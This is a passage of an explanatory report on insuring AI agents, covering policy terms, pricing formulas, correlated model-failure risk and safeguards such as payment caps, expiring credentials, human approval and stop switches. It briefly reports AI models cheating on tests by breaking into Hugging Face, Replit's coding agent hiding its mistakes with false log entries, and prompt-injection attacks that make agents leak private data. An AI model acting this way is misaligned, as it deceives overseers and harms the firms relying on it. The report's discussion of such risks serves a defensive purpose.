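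The four sellers also differ in how closely they examine the AI system. AIUC ties its cover to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. Armilla includes an independent certification of the AI system with each policy and says it has drawn on more than 500 evaluations. Hindustan Times reports that insurers often base AI policies on simulations of how frequently a system makes errors.

Testudo asks for much less. Its chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told Ross (2026) that it can quote a price within an hour from "high-level factors" such as the model's provider and the business use. Before its launch, it also promised to avoid invasive audits. This makes the policy easy to buy, but an insurer that quotes so quickly is unlikely to have checked whether the bank enforces a payment cap.

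Some uses and companies are hard to insure even with these specialists. Armilla avoids medical diagnostics and mental health. Before its launch, Testudo planned to exclude companies that develop generative AI, sell it as a service or adapt an existing model into their own product. On those terms, it could insure the accounting firm that rents an agent but not the vendor that built it.

Bloomberg Law reports that some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. If the accounting firm declares an agent that pays invoices and then lets it trade currencies, the policy doesn't cover the trades. Among the terms now in use, this one comes fairly close to bounded authority, although it restricts the insurance and doesn't stop the agent from trading.

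Some policies also exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder can't explain. This exclusion could remove much of the cover for agents built on large language models. Anthropic acknowledges in its stock market listing disclosures that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior".

Unlike the liability policies of Armilla and Testudo, Cowbell's forthcoming policy for AI agents that exceed their authority is designed to cover the policyholder's own losses as well as claims by others. The National Law Review lists misdirected transactions and runaway charges for AI use among the losses the policy could cover.

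### Are the limits large enough?

According to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*, AIUC claims that its policies cover up to $50 million, the same limit as Munich Re's. Armilla offers up to $25 million per organisation.

These limits are more than enough for many deployers. The accounting firm's $600,000 loss from the deleted order records would fall below all of them. But the limits are tiny compared with the potential liabilities of the largest developers. A $50 million policy would pay 0.5% of a $10 billion loss. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors in 2025, over pirated books used to train its models, was thirty times that policy's limit.

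Lewin-Smith, who sells AI insurance, says the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He benefits from talk of a shortage, but Studer, whose company arranges cover for buyers, also sees too little capacity. Studer says this is changing.

A developer may still want a small policy because it shows investors and regulators that an outsider has examined the company's AI and was willing to risk money on it. That gives the insurer some influence, though probably not enough to get the developer to accept a costly restriction on what its models may do.

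### What the market claims to cover

Leung and colleagues made the most detailed map of this market, comparing 55 threats, such as hijacked agents and false statements by a chatbot, with 26 insurance products. The products were 14 AI policies or add-ons, six traditional kinds of policy and six exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 threat-product combinations as affirmative, silent, excluded or without a public position.

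About two-thirds of the combinations had no public position. Of the other 461, 52.7% were affirmative, 27.5% silent and 19.7% excluded. These figures can easily make coverage look more common than it is. More than half of the products in the study were AI policies, which helps explain why just over half of the positions were affirmative. The percentages also give a small startup's policy the same weight as a traditional kind of policy that thousands of businesses hold. They are compatible with the estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure is silent, because that estimate measures the amount of risk rather than the number of positions.

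The study relies on public statements, including product pages and press releases, because insurers seldom publish their full policies. If an insurer advertised cover for "hallucination", the coders marked the cover as affirmative without knowing what the contract excluded. Leung and colleagues say their affirmative count is therefore an upper bound and does not predict whether an insurer would pay a claim.

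They sort the threats into four tiers:

| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| Affirmatively insured | False outputs, model drift, copyright infringement |
| Silent | Employees' unapproved use of AI tools, attacks that run up computing bills |
| Actively excluded | AI-related claims under Berkley's absolute exclusion |
| Outside conventional insurance | Some dangerous agent designs, deliberate lies about AI, failure of a widely used model |

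The fourth tier includes the combination that the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent can read private data, receive content from untrusted sources and send messages outside the company. An attacker can hide an instruction in an email to make such an agent send the private data out. Leung and colleagues argue that the firm should remove one of the three abilities before it considers insurance. They also suggest that insurers take the combination into account when selecting customers and setting policy conditions, before they try to price it. These recommendations support bounded authority, but Leung and colleagues found no product that appears to price an agent's configuration directly.

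### When an agent with valid credentials causes a loss

Suppose the wholesaler gives its accounting firm's agent a valid login to its bank account, with no payment cap. The agent confuses two companies with similar names and sends $200,000 to the wrong one, which withdraws the money and disappears. Nobody broke into a computer or deceived the agent. The wholesaler could claim on its insurance or seek the money from the accounting firm, which might then claim on its own policy.

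The result would be different if a criminal had sent the agent a forged invoice. The table shows how each policy would likely respond if it contains no AI exclusion, though the wording of a particular policy could change any of these results.

| Policy | The agent chooses the wrong recipient | A forged invoice deceives the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler's cyber policy | Probably does not pay | May pay if the criminal broke into a system |
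| Wholesaler's crime policy | Often does not pay | Probably pays, perhaps up to a lower limit |
| Accounting firm's professional liability policy | Probably pays if the firm was negligent | Probably pays if the firm was negligent |
| General liability policy of either firm | Probably does not pay | Probably does not pay |

Cyber insurance is a poor fit because the agent used a login that the wholesaler gave it. A policy may require a security failure or unauthorised access, and there was neither here. National Law Review notes that an insurer may accept that a policy covers cyber incidents but deny that it covers a model's mistakes. The wholesaler would have a better argument if an attacker had taken control of the agent through hidden instructions, although the insurer could still dispute that this was unauthorised access.

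Crime insurance coverage depends on whether fraud or error caused the loss. Chubb's guide considers nearly the same case, in which a finance tool sends payments to the wrong recipient, and warns that many crime policies do not cover pure error. The wholesaler has a stronger claim if the invoice was forged, but the policy may set a lower limit for losses in which a criminal tricks the victim into paying. If that limit is $50,000, the wholesaler bears at least $150,000.

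The accounting firm's professional liability policy is the most likely to cover the loss, because the wholesaler can argue that it paid for competent bookkeeping and did not get it. The insurer might reply that the agent's choice was not a professional service. If the policy contains Berkley's exclusion, the claim almost certainly fails. If the wholesaler had run the agent itself, it would have no bookkeeper to claim against.

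General liability insurance covers injury and physical damage, and misdirected money is usually neither, so CG 40 47 makes little difference to this loss. It would make a large difference if the agent controlled a forklift and hit a visitor, because the exclusion would remove cover that a general liability policy would normally provide for the injury.

An affirmative policy could fill some of these gaps, but the wholesaler would have to choose the right one. Armilla's policy for agent failures covers claims by other people, so it could help the accounting firm but would not reimburse the wholesaler for its own mistake. Cowbell's policy could cover the wholesaler's loss directly if the payment counts as a misdirected transaction. But because the wholesaler set no payment cap, the insurer could argue that the agent had permission to send the $200,000.

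## Can insurers price the risk?

To insure the wholesaler's payment agent at a profit, an insurer has to estimate how often the agent will cause a loss and how large the losses will be. It also needs enough money to survive a bad year and a premium that the wholesaler will accept. In 1982 the insurance scholar Baruch Berliner set out a list of criteria for judging whether a risk is insurable. Leung and colleagues condense them to six and score several AI risks on each:

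| Criterion | False outputs | Agent with the "lethal trifecta" | Failure of a widely used model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | Met | Partly met | Met |
| Probability and size are measurable | Met | Partly met | Partly met |
| The maximum loss is bounded | Met | Met | Not met |
| Losses are independent | Met | Met | Not met |
| The premium is affordable | Met | Partly met | Not met |
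| Moral hazard is manageable | Met | Partly met | Met |

These scores are judgements, and the ones for false outputs look generous. Leung and colleagues consider the premium feasible because several insurers quote one, but a quoted price can turn out to be far too low. They also treat false outputs as mostly independent between firms. But thousands of firms rent the same few models, so one faulty update could make all their agents less accurate on the same day.

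### Accidents and predictable losses

Most errors by the wholesaler's agent would count as chance events, because nobody can say in advance which invoice it will misread. But if the agent reliably misreads one invoice in 200, the wholesaler faces a running cost rather than a risk. An insurer would just charge the wholesaler that cost plus its own expenses.

A firm can also set up its agent so badly that a loss is almost inevitable. The lethal trifecta only partly meets the first criterion because an agent with that combination of permissions is always open to attack, and chance mostly determines when the attack comes.

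### Estimating frequency and size

A car insurer can estimate next year's claims from millions of past ones. No comparable record exists for AI agents. Zhu (2026) points out in *Insurance of Agentic AI* that models, safeguards and laws are all changing quickly, so old claims may be a poor guide to new ones. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete without human help is doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, an agent that can handle a one-hour task when an annual policy begins can handle an eight-hour task at renewal.

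The risk doesn't necessarily rise eightfold too. A more capable agent may misread fewer invoices, but the wholesaler may also trust it with larger ones. An insurer relying on last year's claims could therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk.

Trout and colleagues conclude that insurability is "trending the wrong way", mainly because the worst incidents are getting worse. They contrast a refund policy invented by Air Canada's chatbot with later lawsuits over deaths and lost business. In one of these, Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, blames false statements by Google's AI search for tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts. This is thin evidence of a trend. The later cases are claims, and a court may award much less. The worst incident would also tend to get worse as more people used AI, even if each use stayed equally risky.

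Trout and colleagues are more optimistic about frequency. For their report, AIUC built an index that compares the growth of AI incidents with the growth of AI use. It measures incidents by combining reports in a public database, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic on matters such as banned accounts and harmful content. It measures use by combining user numbers, messages, the volume of text that models process, and business spending on AI models, which gets double weight.

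| Measure | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| Usage | 1.0 | 19.3 |
| Incidents per unit of usage | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% in two years. AIUC recalculated the ratio leaving out one or two data series at a time, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions.

This check would catch one misleading series, but not a flaw that all of them share. They all miss most failures inside businesses, which firms have good reason to keep quiet and which an insurer of business agents most needs to know about. Some of the incidents also have little to do with such insurance. For example, the number of accounts Anthropic bans is almost no help in estimating the chance that a payment agent will pay the wrong supplier.

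Trout and colleagues acknowledge many of these problems. They warn that the index has only three annual data points and mixes actual harm with harm that companies prevented. Public databases probably miss a growing share of incidents as AI failures become less newsworthy, which would exaggerate the improvement. Newer models also process far more text to answer the same question, which inflates usage. Counting prevented harm may instead make the improvement look too small.

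Their only comparison within a single company shows much slower progress. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's content moderation cases grew 5.1-fold while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so cases per message fell by about 12%, compared with an average fall of 56% a year for the full index. The gap may only reflect OpenAI getting better at detecting harmful content, but it is still a reason not to give the 80% figure much weight.

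Even a real 80% fall would not make agents cheaper to insure if the average incident became five times as costly. A firm's total risk can also rise as its agent improves, if the firm uses it more. If the wholesaler uses its agent 19 times as much and errors per use fall by 80%, it will have nearly four times as many errors. Trout and colleagues sensibly recommend basing premiums on a firm's use of AI, not just its revenue or number of employees.

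The report's authors also have commercial interests. Trout and three of his co-authors work for AIUC. Others work for the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, OpenAI and Anthropic. Many of the rest work for universities and research institutes, and the report notes that Trout's co-authors do not necessarily endorse all of it. A larger AI insurance market would benefit most of these companies, which is a good reason to be cautious about the report's prediction that cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates.

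### Can tests replace claims data?

Trout and colleagues propose that insurers test each agent instead of waiting for claims. In a performance evaluation, testers give the agent realistic work and count its mistakes, which helps the insurer estimate how often losses will happen. In red teaming, testers attack the agent to see how much damage they can make it do, which helps the insurer estimate how bad a loss could be. The insurer would combine the results in a formula:

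premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

"Exposure" is how much the firm uses the agent. The next two factors adjust for the agent's design and the industry it works in, and "accumulation" adds a charge for losses that could affect many policyholders at once.

Suppose the wholesaler's agent pays 50,000 invoices a year. Tests suggest that it gets one payment in 10,000 wrong, and the average mistake costs $1,000 after the wholesaler has recovered what it can. The expected annual loss is 5 × $1,000, or $5,000. If the insurer multiplies this by 0.8 because the bank enforces a payment cap, by 1 for the industry and by 1.2 for accumulation, it gets $4,800. With a 10% profit margin, the premium is about $5,300. The adjustments are the weak point, because the insurer has no claims data to calculate the 0.8 or the 1.2.

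Unlike past claims, tests measure the agent that the firm uses now, and they can distinguish between systems that look alike. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from comparable models by different developers and got very different results. Testers can also run an agent thousands of times at low cost, whereas nobody can crash thousands of cars to rate one model.

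If an agent makes no mistakes on 3,000 test invoices, the insurer can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below one in 1,000. At 50,000 invoices a year, that would still allow up to 50 errors a year on average. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, the insurer would need about three million test invoices without a mistake. These figures hold only if the test invoices resemble the ones the agent will handle in use, including forgeries.

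Red teaming can't establish a maximum loss, although Trout and colleagues say that it "bounds the upper end" of possible losses. A failed attack shows only that those testers did not succeed, and a better attacker might. If testers trick the agent into sending $300,000, the insurer knows only that the worst loss is at least that much. A payment cap enforced by the bank does set a maximum, as long as it holds.

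An agent may also score well by cheating, as OpenAI's models tried to do when they broke into Hugging Face. A score applies only to the version tested, so an insurer would have to repeat the tests whenever the agent's model or permissions changed. Trout and colleagues suggest testing as often as every quarter. Insurers might also get data from records of an agent's everyday actions.

Zhu recommends combining tests with other evidence, including claims for similar human mistakes and a list of imagined disasters with an estimated cost for each. He argues that the authority a firm gives its agent should be one of the main factors in the price, because it affects how often losses happen and how large they are. The same model is a small risk when it drafts emails for an employee to check and a much larger one when it controls a bank account. His argument is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how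 much any particular permission should add to a premium.

### How a cap changes the size of losses

Suppose an agent causes one incident a year and the loss X follows a simple rule:

P(X > x) = 1,000/x for x above $1,000

Suppose every incident involving an AI agent costs at least $1,000, one in ten costs more than $10,000, one in a hundred more than $100,000, and one in ten thousand more than $10 million. Insurers fear this pattern of many small losses and a few enormous ones from AI agents.

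Now suppose enforced limits on the agent hold the year's loss to a maximum of c. The average loss is the area under the curve that gives the probability of exceeding each amount. That probability is 1 up to $1,000 and 1,000/x from there to c, so

mean = 1,000 + ∫ (1,000/x) dx = 1,000 × (1 + ln(c/1,000))

where the integral runs from 1,000 to c. The standard deviation measures how widely losses spread around the average. To find it, we first need the average of the squared loss:

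mean square = 1,000² + ∫ 2x × (1,000/x) dx = 2,000c − 1,000,000

The standard deviation is the square root of the mean square minus the square of the mean.

| Maximum loss | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | about $5,600 | about $12,900 |
| $10 million | about $10,200 | about $141,000 |

The higher maximum raises the mean by 82% but makes the standard deviation almost eleven times as large. The whole difference comes from the one incident in a hundred that exceeds $100,000. With no maximum, the logarithm grows without limit, so the mean is infinite and no finite premium would be enough.

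An insurer cares about the spread because it has to pay claims in bad years as well as average ones. It therefore holds capital, which is money beyond the claims it expects. Investors want a return on that capital, and policyholders pay for it through their premiums. For n similar, independent policies with mean μ and standard deviation σ, one simple rule is

premium = μ + r × k × σ/√n

where k is the number of standard deviations the insurer wants to survive and r is the return investors demand. With 100 policies, three standard deviations of capital and a 10% return, the premium is about $6,000 when the maximum loss is $100,000 and about $14,400 when it is $10 million, before expenses. A cautious insurer would hold more than this, since three standard deviations is a weak safeguard when a few losses are so extreme.

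The insurer could get the first set of figures without restricting the agent, by selling a policy with a $100,000 limit, but the wholesaler would then bear the rest of any larger loss. If the agent cannot lose more than $100,000, the same cheap policy covers any loss in full.

This only works if the cap is reliable. Suppose the agent gets around it in one incident out of ten, and the loss can then reach $10 million. The mean rises by 8%, to about $6,100, but the standard deviation more than triples, to about $46,300. An insurer that gives a large discount for a cap therefore needs good evidence that the cap holds.

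Some losses are hard to cap in dollars. A bank can reject a payment above $5,000, but there is no similar way to cap the harm from a leaked customer list or a forklift accident. A firm can limit how many records its agent reads or how fast the forklift moves, but the insurer still has to estimate what the remaining harm could cost.

### Why caps do not make losses independent

Insurance works well when one policyholder's losses are unrelated to another's. With enough independent policies, unusually high and low losses nearly cancel out, so the average loss becomes predictable. When many policyholders use the same AI model, their losses can be linked, which makes the average harder to predict.

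Suppose every policyholder's agent uses the same model. In a normal year, the expected loss per policy is a = $10,000. With probability p = 1%, the model has a serious fault and the expected loss on every policy rises to b = $1 million. Let v be the average variance of one policy's loss once we know which kind of year it is, and assume that losses are otherwise independent. Across n policies,

variance of the average loss = v/n + p(1 − p)(b − a)²

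More policies shrink the first term towards zero but leave the second unchanged. It equals 0.01 × 0.99 × 990,000², and its square root is about $98,500. If each policy has a standard deviation of $100,000 in either kind of year, the results are:

| Number of policies | Standard deviation of the average loss, no shared fault | With a possible shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $140,400 |
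| 100 | $10,000 | $99,000 |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $98,500 |

With 10,000 policies, the insurer expects to pay about $199 million a year. In a year when the model fails, the insurer pays about $10 billion, or fifty years of expected claims.

Capping each agent's losses makes this disaster smaller. With a cap of $100,000 a year, the standard deviation can't fall below about $9,000, and a model failure costs at most $1 billion. That is still about nine years of expected claims, and selling more policies doesn't help, because each one adds another loss to the same bad year.

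An insurer could spread its policies across different models instead. If it divides them equally among three models that fail independently, the lowest possible standard deviation falls from $98,500 to about $56,900. Using more models could lower it further, but three providers dominate the market.

The 1% probability is only an illustration, because no AI model failure has yet caused a large loss across many firms. There have been smaller warnings. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, found it too flattering, and reversed the change a week later. Researchers found a weakness that affected every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce platform and could have exposed customer data.

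Trout and colleagues offer two reasons why a provider's failure might do less damage. Providers run several kinds of model, which tend to fail in different ways, and most software developers keep a backup from another provider. A backup helps when a model stops working, but it helps much less when the model keeps working and sends money to the wrong people, because the damage may be done before anyone thinks of switching.

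Losses can also be correlated when firms use different models. Three companies provide about 60% of the cloud computing that agents run on. A malicious instruction might spread from one firm's agent to another's, though such attacks have appeared only in research demonstrations. A court ruling that expands liability could increase claims against thousands of firms at once.

Insurers can exclude losses caused by model providers' failures, as Trout and colleagues recommend for now. This exclusion protects the insurer but leaves each firm with the loss it can do least to prevent. It may also be hard to apply, because the insurer has to show that a fault in the model, rather than the firm's own instructions or settings, caused the loss.

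### Affordable premiums and moral hazard

Correlation has a large effect on price. In the example with a shared model, the expected loss averages $19,900 per policy, but the insurer needs about $980,000 more per policy to survive a failure. If investors want a 10% return on that money, the premium comes to nearly $118,000, about six times the expected loss, and few buyers would pay that much. With the $100,000 cap, the premium falls to about $19,800 by the same calculation. Real insurers would charge less for the capital, because the same money can also cover hurricane losses, and the two rarely happen in the same year.

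Cyber insurance shows what can happen when this kind of risk is expensive to insure. Cyber insurers pass about half of their premiums to reinsurers, and many potential buyers cannot afford cover. For insured businesses, insurance pays for only 28% of losses in the average breach, according to figures Trout and colleagues cite. They expect private insurers to offer some cover for AI disasters costing less than $50 billion and almost none for larger ones, where governments would have to bear most of the loss.

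Moral hazard is probably easier to manage for AI agents than for many other risks, if the insurer can see what the agent is allowed to do. A car insurer can't easily tell whether a driver has become careless, but a bank can show whether the wholesaler's payment cap is still $5,000. Moral hazard is harder to manage when employees use AI tools without their employer's approval, and Leung and colleagues score that risk as failing this criterion.

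Insurance can also encourage criminals, because a ransom is easier to collect from a victim whose insurer will pay. Trout and colleagues note that cyber insurers have long struggled with this, and they expect the same trouble with criminal misuse of AI. A deductible gives the wholesaler a reason to be careful, but it does not deter a forger.

### Have insurers priced new risks before?

Insurers have often sold cover for new technologies before they had many claims to learn from. Trout examines how they priced nuclear accidents, cyberattacks, pandemics and terrorism, and concludes that they do well when they recognise a risk, even with little data on it.

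Nuclear power is his best example. A 1981 study calculated that insurers' premiums implied one serious accident in every 400 years of reactor operation. A government-commissioned report in 1975 had estimated one in every 20,000 years. In 1992, a review of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

This is impressive, but it is weaker evidence that insurers can price AI risk than it first appears. The 1981 study came two years after the Three Mile Island accident, so the premiums may have reflected the accident as well as good judgement, although Trout and colleagues say that insurers' pricing was already accurate in the 1970s. A premium also includes a margin for uncertainty, so an insurer that charges extra because it knows little will seem to predict frequent accidents. In this case, the higher estimate turned out to be more accurate.

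Nuclear reactors were also much easier for insurers to study than AI agents are. Nuclear insurers could send engineers to a small number of reactors that changed slowly over decades, while an AI insurer may have thousands of policyholders whose agents change every few months. Nuclear insurers also never tried to cover the worst accidents in full. Trout notes that their maximum cover, adjusted for inflation, has not grown substantially since 1957.

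Cyber insurance is a closer comparison. In 2017 two large attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $3 billion in insured losses. American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims that year, partly because some of the largest NotPetya claims, including one by the drug company Merck, fell on property insurers whose policies did not mention cyberattacks. Trout takes the low figure as a sign that cyber insurers had priced such attacks well, but it leaves out what the property insurers paid. Silent coverage for AI, under policies that don't mention it, could hide losses in the same way.

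Cyber insurers did much worse in 2020 and 2021, when a surge in ransomware forced them to raise premiums sharply. Trout blames the pandemic, which moved employees onto poorly protected home computers. Life insurers, who had planned for pandemics, coped fairly well. Many property insurers had not expected long lockdowns and took heavy losses on business interruption cover, sometimes after courts rejected their argument that the policy excluded pandemics.

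Insurers were even less prepared for the attacks of 11 September 2001. Until then they had usually covered terrorism under ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. Afterwards, the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold.

Trout explains these failures by saying that insurers can price "known unknowns" but not "unknown unknowns". The distinction is useful but easier to apply after a loss than before it. Terrorists had already caused losses of hundreds of millions of dollars before 2001, and everyone knew that pandemics happened. Insurers had not foreseen how large the losses could be or which policies would have to cover them. For AI agents, a misdirected payment is clearly a known risk, but the effects of millions of agents dealing with one another are much less familiar.

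The record supports selling modest policies for agents with limited authority, where the insurer could absorb the cost of a bad estimate. It gives much less support for selling large policies for agents with broad access.

An insurer can get good results across a whole market without being able to tell a careful firm from a careless one. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, doubt that insurers will be able to make this distinction among the leading AI developers. They expect premiums to depend on simple facts such as a company's size and the industries it serves. A firm that restricts its agent would then pay the same as a similar firm that does not.

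Trout replies that even a crude premium makes a company pay more as it expands a risky activity, which may discourage it from expanding too quickly. An insurer can also insist on a precaution without knowing exactly what it is worth. It may not know whether a $5,000 payment cap should reduce the wholesaler's premium by 10% or 40%, but it can still refuse to cover an agent that has no cap.

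## What limits could an insurer require?

An insurer could require seven safeguards before it covers an AI agent: a payment cap, a list of permitted actions, a list of approved recipients, narrow login credentials that expire, human approval of irreversible acts, a way to stop the agent, and complete records. Records don't restrict the agent, but without them an insurer can't tell whether the other safeguards worked.

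Insurers already set similar limits for people. They commonly give each underwriter, the employee who decides which risks to accept, a document stating what they may approve alone. SAS (2025), a software company, calls these documents "underwriting authority grants" and uses them as a model for dividing work between AI agents and human underwriters.

Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers sell policies, extends the idea to outside firms. An insurer there can let another firm, called a coverholder, sell policies on its behalf under a binding authority agreement. The agreement typically states which kinds of risk the coverholder may accept, in which countries, up to what amount on each policy, and how much premium it may collect in a year. The coverholder refers anything beyond those limits to the insurer. Insurers therefore have long experience in setting limits on delegated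 authority. But a coverholder that breaks its limits can lose its business, and because an AI agent has nothing comparable to lose, an insurer has a greater need for software that enforces the limits.

The safeguards reduce different parts of the risk:

| Safeguard | Frequency of losses | Size of each loss | Correlated losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Lower | Smaller | Smaller |
| Caps on amounts | Little change | Much smaller | Smaller |
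| Approved recipients | Lower for fraud | Smaller, since the money is easier to recover | Little change |
| Narrow, expiring credentials | Lower for theft | Smaller | Less spread between systems |
| Human approval | Lower for large losses | Smaller | Less likely, if people catch the shared error |
| A way to stop the agent | No change | Smaller | Smaller, if firms learn of a fault quickly |
| Complete records | Little change | Smaller, if someone reads them | Easier to trace |

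These entries follow from how each safeguard works. Insurers don't yet have the claims data to test them.

### Permitted actions

A list of permitted actions rules out whole kinds of loss. An agent that can only pay invoices cannot take out a loan or delete the supplier database. Software has to enforce the list. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, warns that some firms keep their list of approved tools as a document, so their agents keep finding and using tools that nobody has reviewed.

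An insurer can verify the list fairly cheaply by checking the settings and having a tester ask the agent to do something forbidden. The main drawback for the user is inflexibility. If a supplier overcharges the wholesaler and offers a credit, an employee may have to handle it because nobody put credits on the list.

Some permissions are more dangerous when an agent has them together. Trout and colleagues suggest that underwriters check whether a firm's staff know the "rule of two", which broadens the warning about the lethal trifecta. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of three abilities: processing untrusted input, seeing private data, and either communicating outside the firm or making important changes inside it.

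The wholesaler's payment agent breaks the rule because its job requires it to read invoices from outsiders, see the firm's accounts and send money. The firm could split the work between two programs. The first would read each invoice and pass on only the supplier's name, the invoice number and the amount. The second would make the payment without seeing the invoice. An instruction hidden in the invoice could not reach the second program, although a false amount still could. Trout and colleagues regard designs that separate instructions from data as more robust than filters that try to recognise malicious text, because a creative attacker can get past a filter.

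### Caps and approved recipients

Besides capping each action and the total, a firm can cap how fast its agent acts. AWS criticises firms that treat rate limits on tool use only as a way to control costs. Without such limits, a runaway agent can take many actions before anyone responds.

For many kinds of damage, a simple formula gives the most that can go wrong before someone intervenes:

maximum damage = rate of action × time until someone stops it

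If an agent can change 10,000 customer records a minute and an employee needs 15 minutes to notice and stop it, the agent can corrupt 150,000 records. A limit of 10 records a minute would reduce that to 150. Speed limits are useful for data and equipment, where a firm can't directly cap the loss in dollars. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), recommends that financial firms track measures such as the largest value and speed of transactions within an agent's authority, and the time the firm needs to detect and reverse a mistake.

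The best evidence of a payment cap comes from the bank that enforces it, because the bank has no reason to overstate its customer's controls. A cap in the firm's own software is weaker evidence, because the firm's administrator may be able to change it without telling anyone. The drawback of a cap is delay. If many bills are due at the end of the month, the agent may reach its limit and leave some unpaid until an employee steps in.

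A list of approved recipients helps most against fraud. Insurers have already seen human bookkeepers send payments to thieves after receiving an email saying that a supplier had changed banks. Insurers that cover such losses often require a call-back check, meaning that an employee must confirm the new details by telephone before paying. The employee must call a number already on file, because the fraudulent email usually includes a false number too.

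The same check works for an agent if the agent cannot edit the list. An insurer can verify it by comparing changes to the list with the firm's record of calls. New suppliers wait a little longer for their first payment, which is a small inconvenience for a firm that mostly buys from the same companies but a larger one for a firm that finds new sellers every day.

### Credentials

A bank can apply a separate cap to an agent only if it can tell the agent from its owner. *Agent Identity Protocol* (2026), a draft on the website of the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, describes how agents usually present credentials that belong to a human's account, so the service they contact cannot tell whether a person or an agent is acting, or which agent it is. If the wholesaler's agent logs in as the finance director, the bank will apply the director's limits to it.

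An agent needs its own credentials, with only the permissions its task requires. They should also expire, so that a thief has an hour or a day to use them instead of a year. Narrow credentials might have prevented the deletion at PocketOS.

A second draft, IETF's *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026), would put some limits in the agent's credential, including which actions need human approval and how far the agent may act on its own. If many services adopted something like this, an insurer could check an agent's authority in one place. Both documents are still proposals.

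Insurers of digital assets have dealt with an extreme version of the problem, because whoever holds the secret key to a cryptocurrency account can empty it, and usually nobody can reverse the transfer. Keys that a company keeps offline, known as cold storage, are generally easier to insure than keys on computers connected to the internet, but the company can't move the coins instantly. A firm with a payment agent can do something similar by keeping most of its money in an account that the agent cannot reach.

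An insurer can check credentials by asking the bank or cloud provider for a list of them, with their permissions and expiry dates. The user has to spend time setting up the credentials, and one may expire halfway through a long task.

### Human approval

Insurers that cover theft by employees, through fidelity bonds or crime insurance, commonly ask whether two people must authorise a large payment and whether the person who checks the accounts can also send money. These checks, known as dual control, mean that a dishonest bookkeeper needs an accomplice to steal.

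Human approval of an agent's actions reduces mistakes in much the same way. Suppose one in 1,000 of the payments an agent proposes is wrong, and the employee who reviews the payments misses one in five of the wrong ones. If their errors are unrelated, only one payment in 5,000 is wrong after review. In practice the improvement is probably smaller, because an invoice that fools the agent is more likely than average to fool the employee.

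Employee approval is also one of the few safeguards that can stop a correlated loss rather than only reduce it. If a faulty model makes thousands of agents propose bad payments at once, the employees reviewing them can still reject them because their judgment doesn't depend on the model. A second AI agent running on the same model would be a poorer reviewer because it could have the same fault.

A firm can reduce the number of approvals by making more of its agent's actions reversible. It can hold payments for a day before the bank sends them, or keep deleted records for a month. Mistakes then do less damage, and employees can focus on actions nobody can undo, such as a transfer to a stranger or a message to every customer.

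Some software makes an approval requirement easy to check. UiPath's *May 2026* release notes describe a setting in its automation software that stops anyone from creating or publishing an agent without a defined point for human approval. An insurer could confirm in a few minutes that the setting is on. It would then know that the agent has an approval step, but not whether the approver reads what they are approving.

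### Stopping the agent and keeping records

An off switch shortens an incident only if someone or something uses it in time. A speaker quoted in draft minutes from NAIC (2026), the association of American state insurance regulators, warned that one error by an agent can trigger others and spread through a firm's work before a person can intervene. A firm can add an automatic stop, such as a rule that the bank suspends the agent after three rejected payments in an hour.

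A stop switch should cut off the agent's credentials, since an agent that is ignoring its instructions may also ignore an instruction to stop. An insurer can have the firm press the switch and measure how long the agent takes to stop. The main drawback is false alarms, and a sudden stop can also cause mistakes. If the stop comes after the bank sends a payment but before the agent marks the invoice as paid, the agent may pay the invoice again when it restarts.

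Records show whether a limit held and how a loss happened. AIUC argues that firms should record what an agent did, including each use of a tool, the permissions it used and any human approval. It gives less weight to the agent's written reasoning, which may not match the steps the model actually took. The agent must not be able to edit the records, or it could hide its mistakes with false entries, as Replit's coding agent did. Good records cost money to store and may contain private data or help someone who sues the firm.

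Guidance that isn't about insurance coverage often includes the same safeguards. A University of California, Berkeley, framework calls for emergency shutdown, full activity logs and managed permissions for the two most autonomous of its six levels of AI system, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight*. *Executive Summary Agentic AI in Insurance*, from the insurance trade association LOMA, is stricter. It advises insurers that use agents never to deploy one without an off switch, unalterable logs and human approval for irreversible or regulated actions.

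### What AIUC-1 asks for

AIUC-1, the standard that AIUC ties to its insurance, is the closest thing to a documented insurance requirement that agents operate within limits. Outside auditors check a firm's controls, and AIUC runs regular technical tests and then decides whether to issue a certificate. The July 2026 release divides its controls into things a firm "should" do and things it "may" do.

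| Safeguard | "Should" | "May" |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Restrict the agent to approved functions and check the details of each tool call | Check each action against a policy just before it runs |
| Caps | Enforce "rate limits and transaction caps for autonomous tool use" | |
| Approved recipients | No specific rule for payees | |
| Credentials | Limit access to data that the task needs | Give each agent its own identity and temporary permissions |
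| Human approval | | Require it for sensitive operations |
| Stopping the agent | Let users pause or stop it, but only if the firm selects this optional requirement | |
| Records | Log the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls | Record the full chain of actions and make tampering evident |

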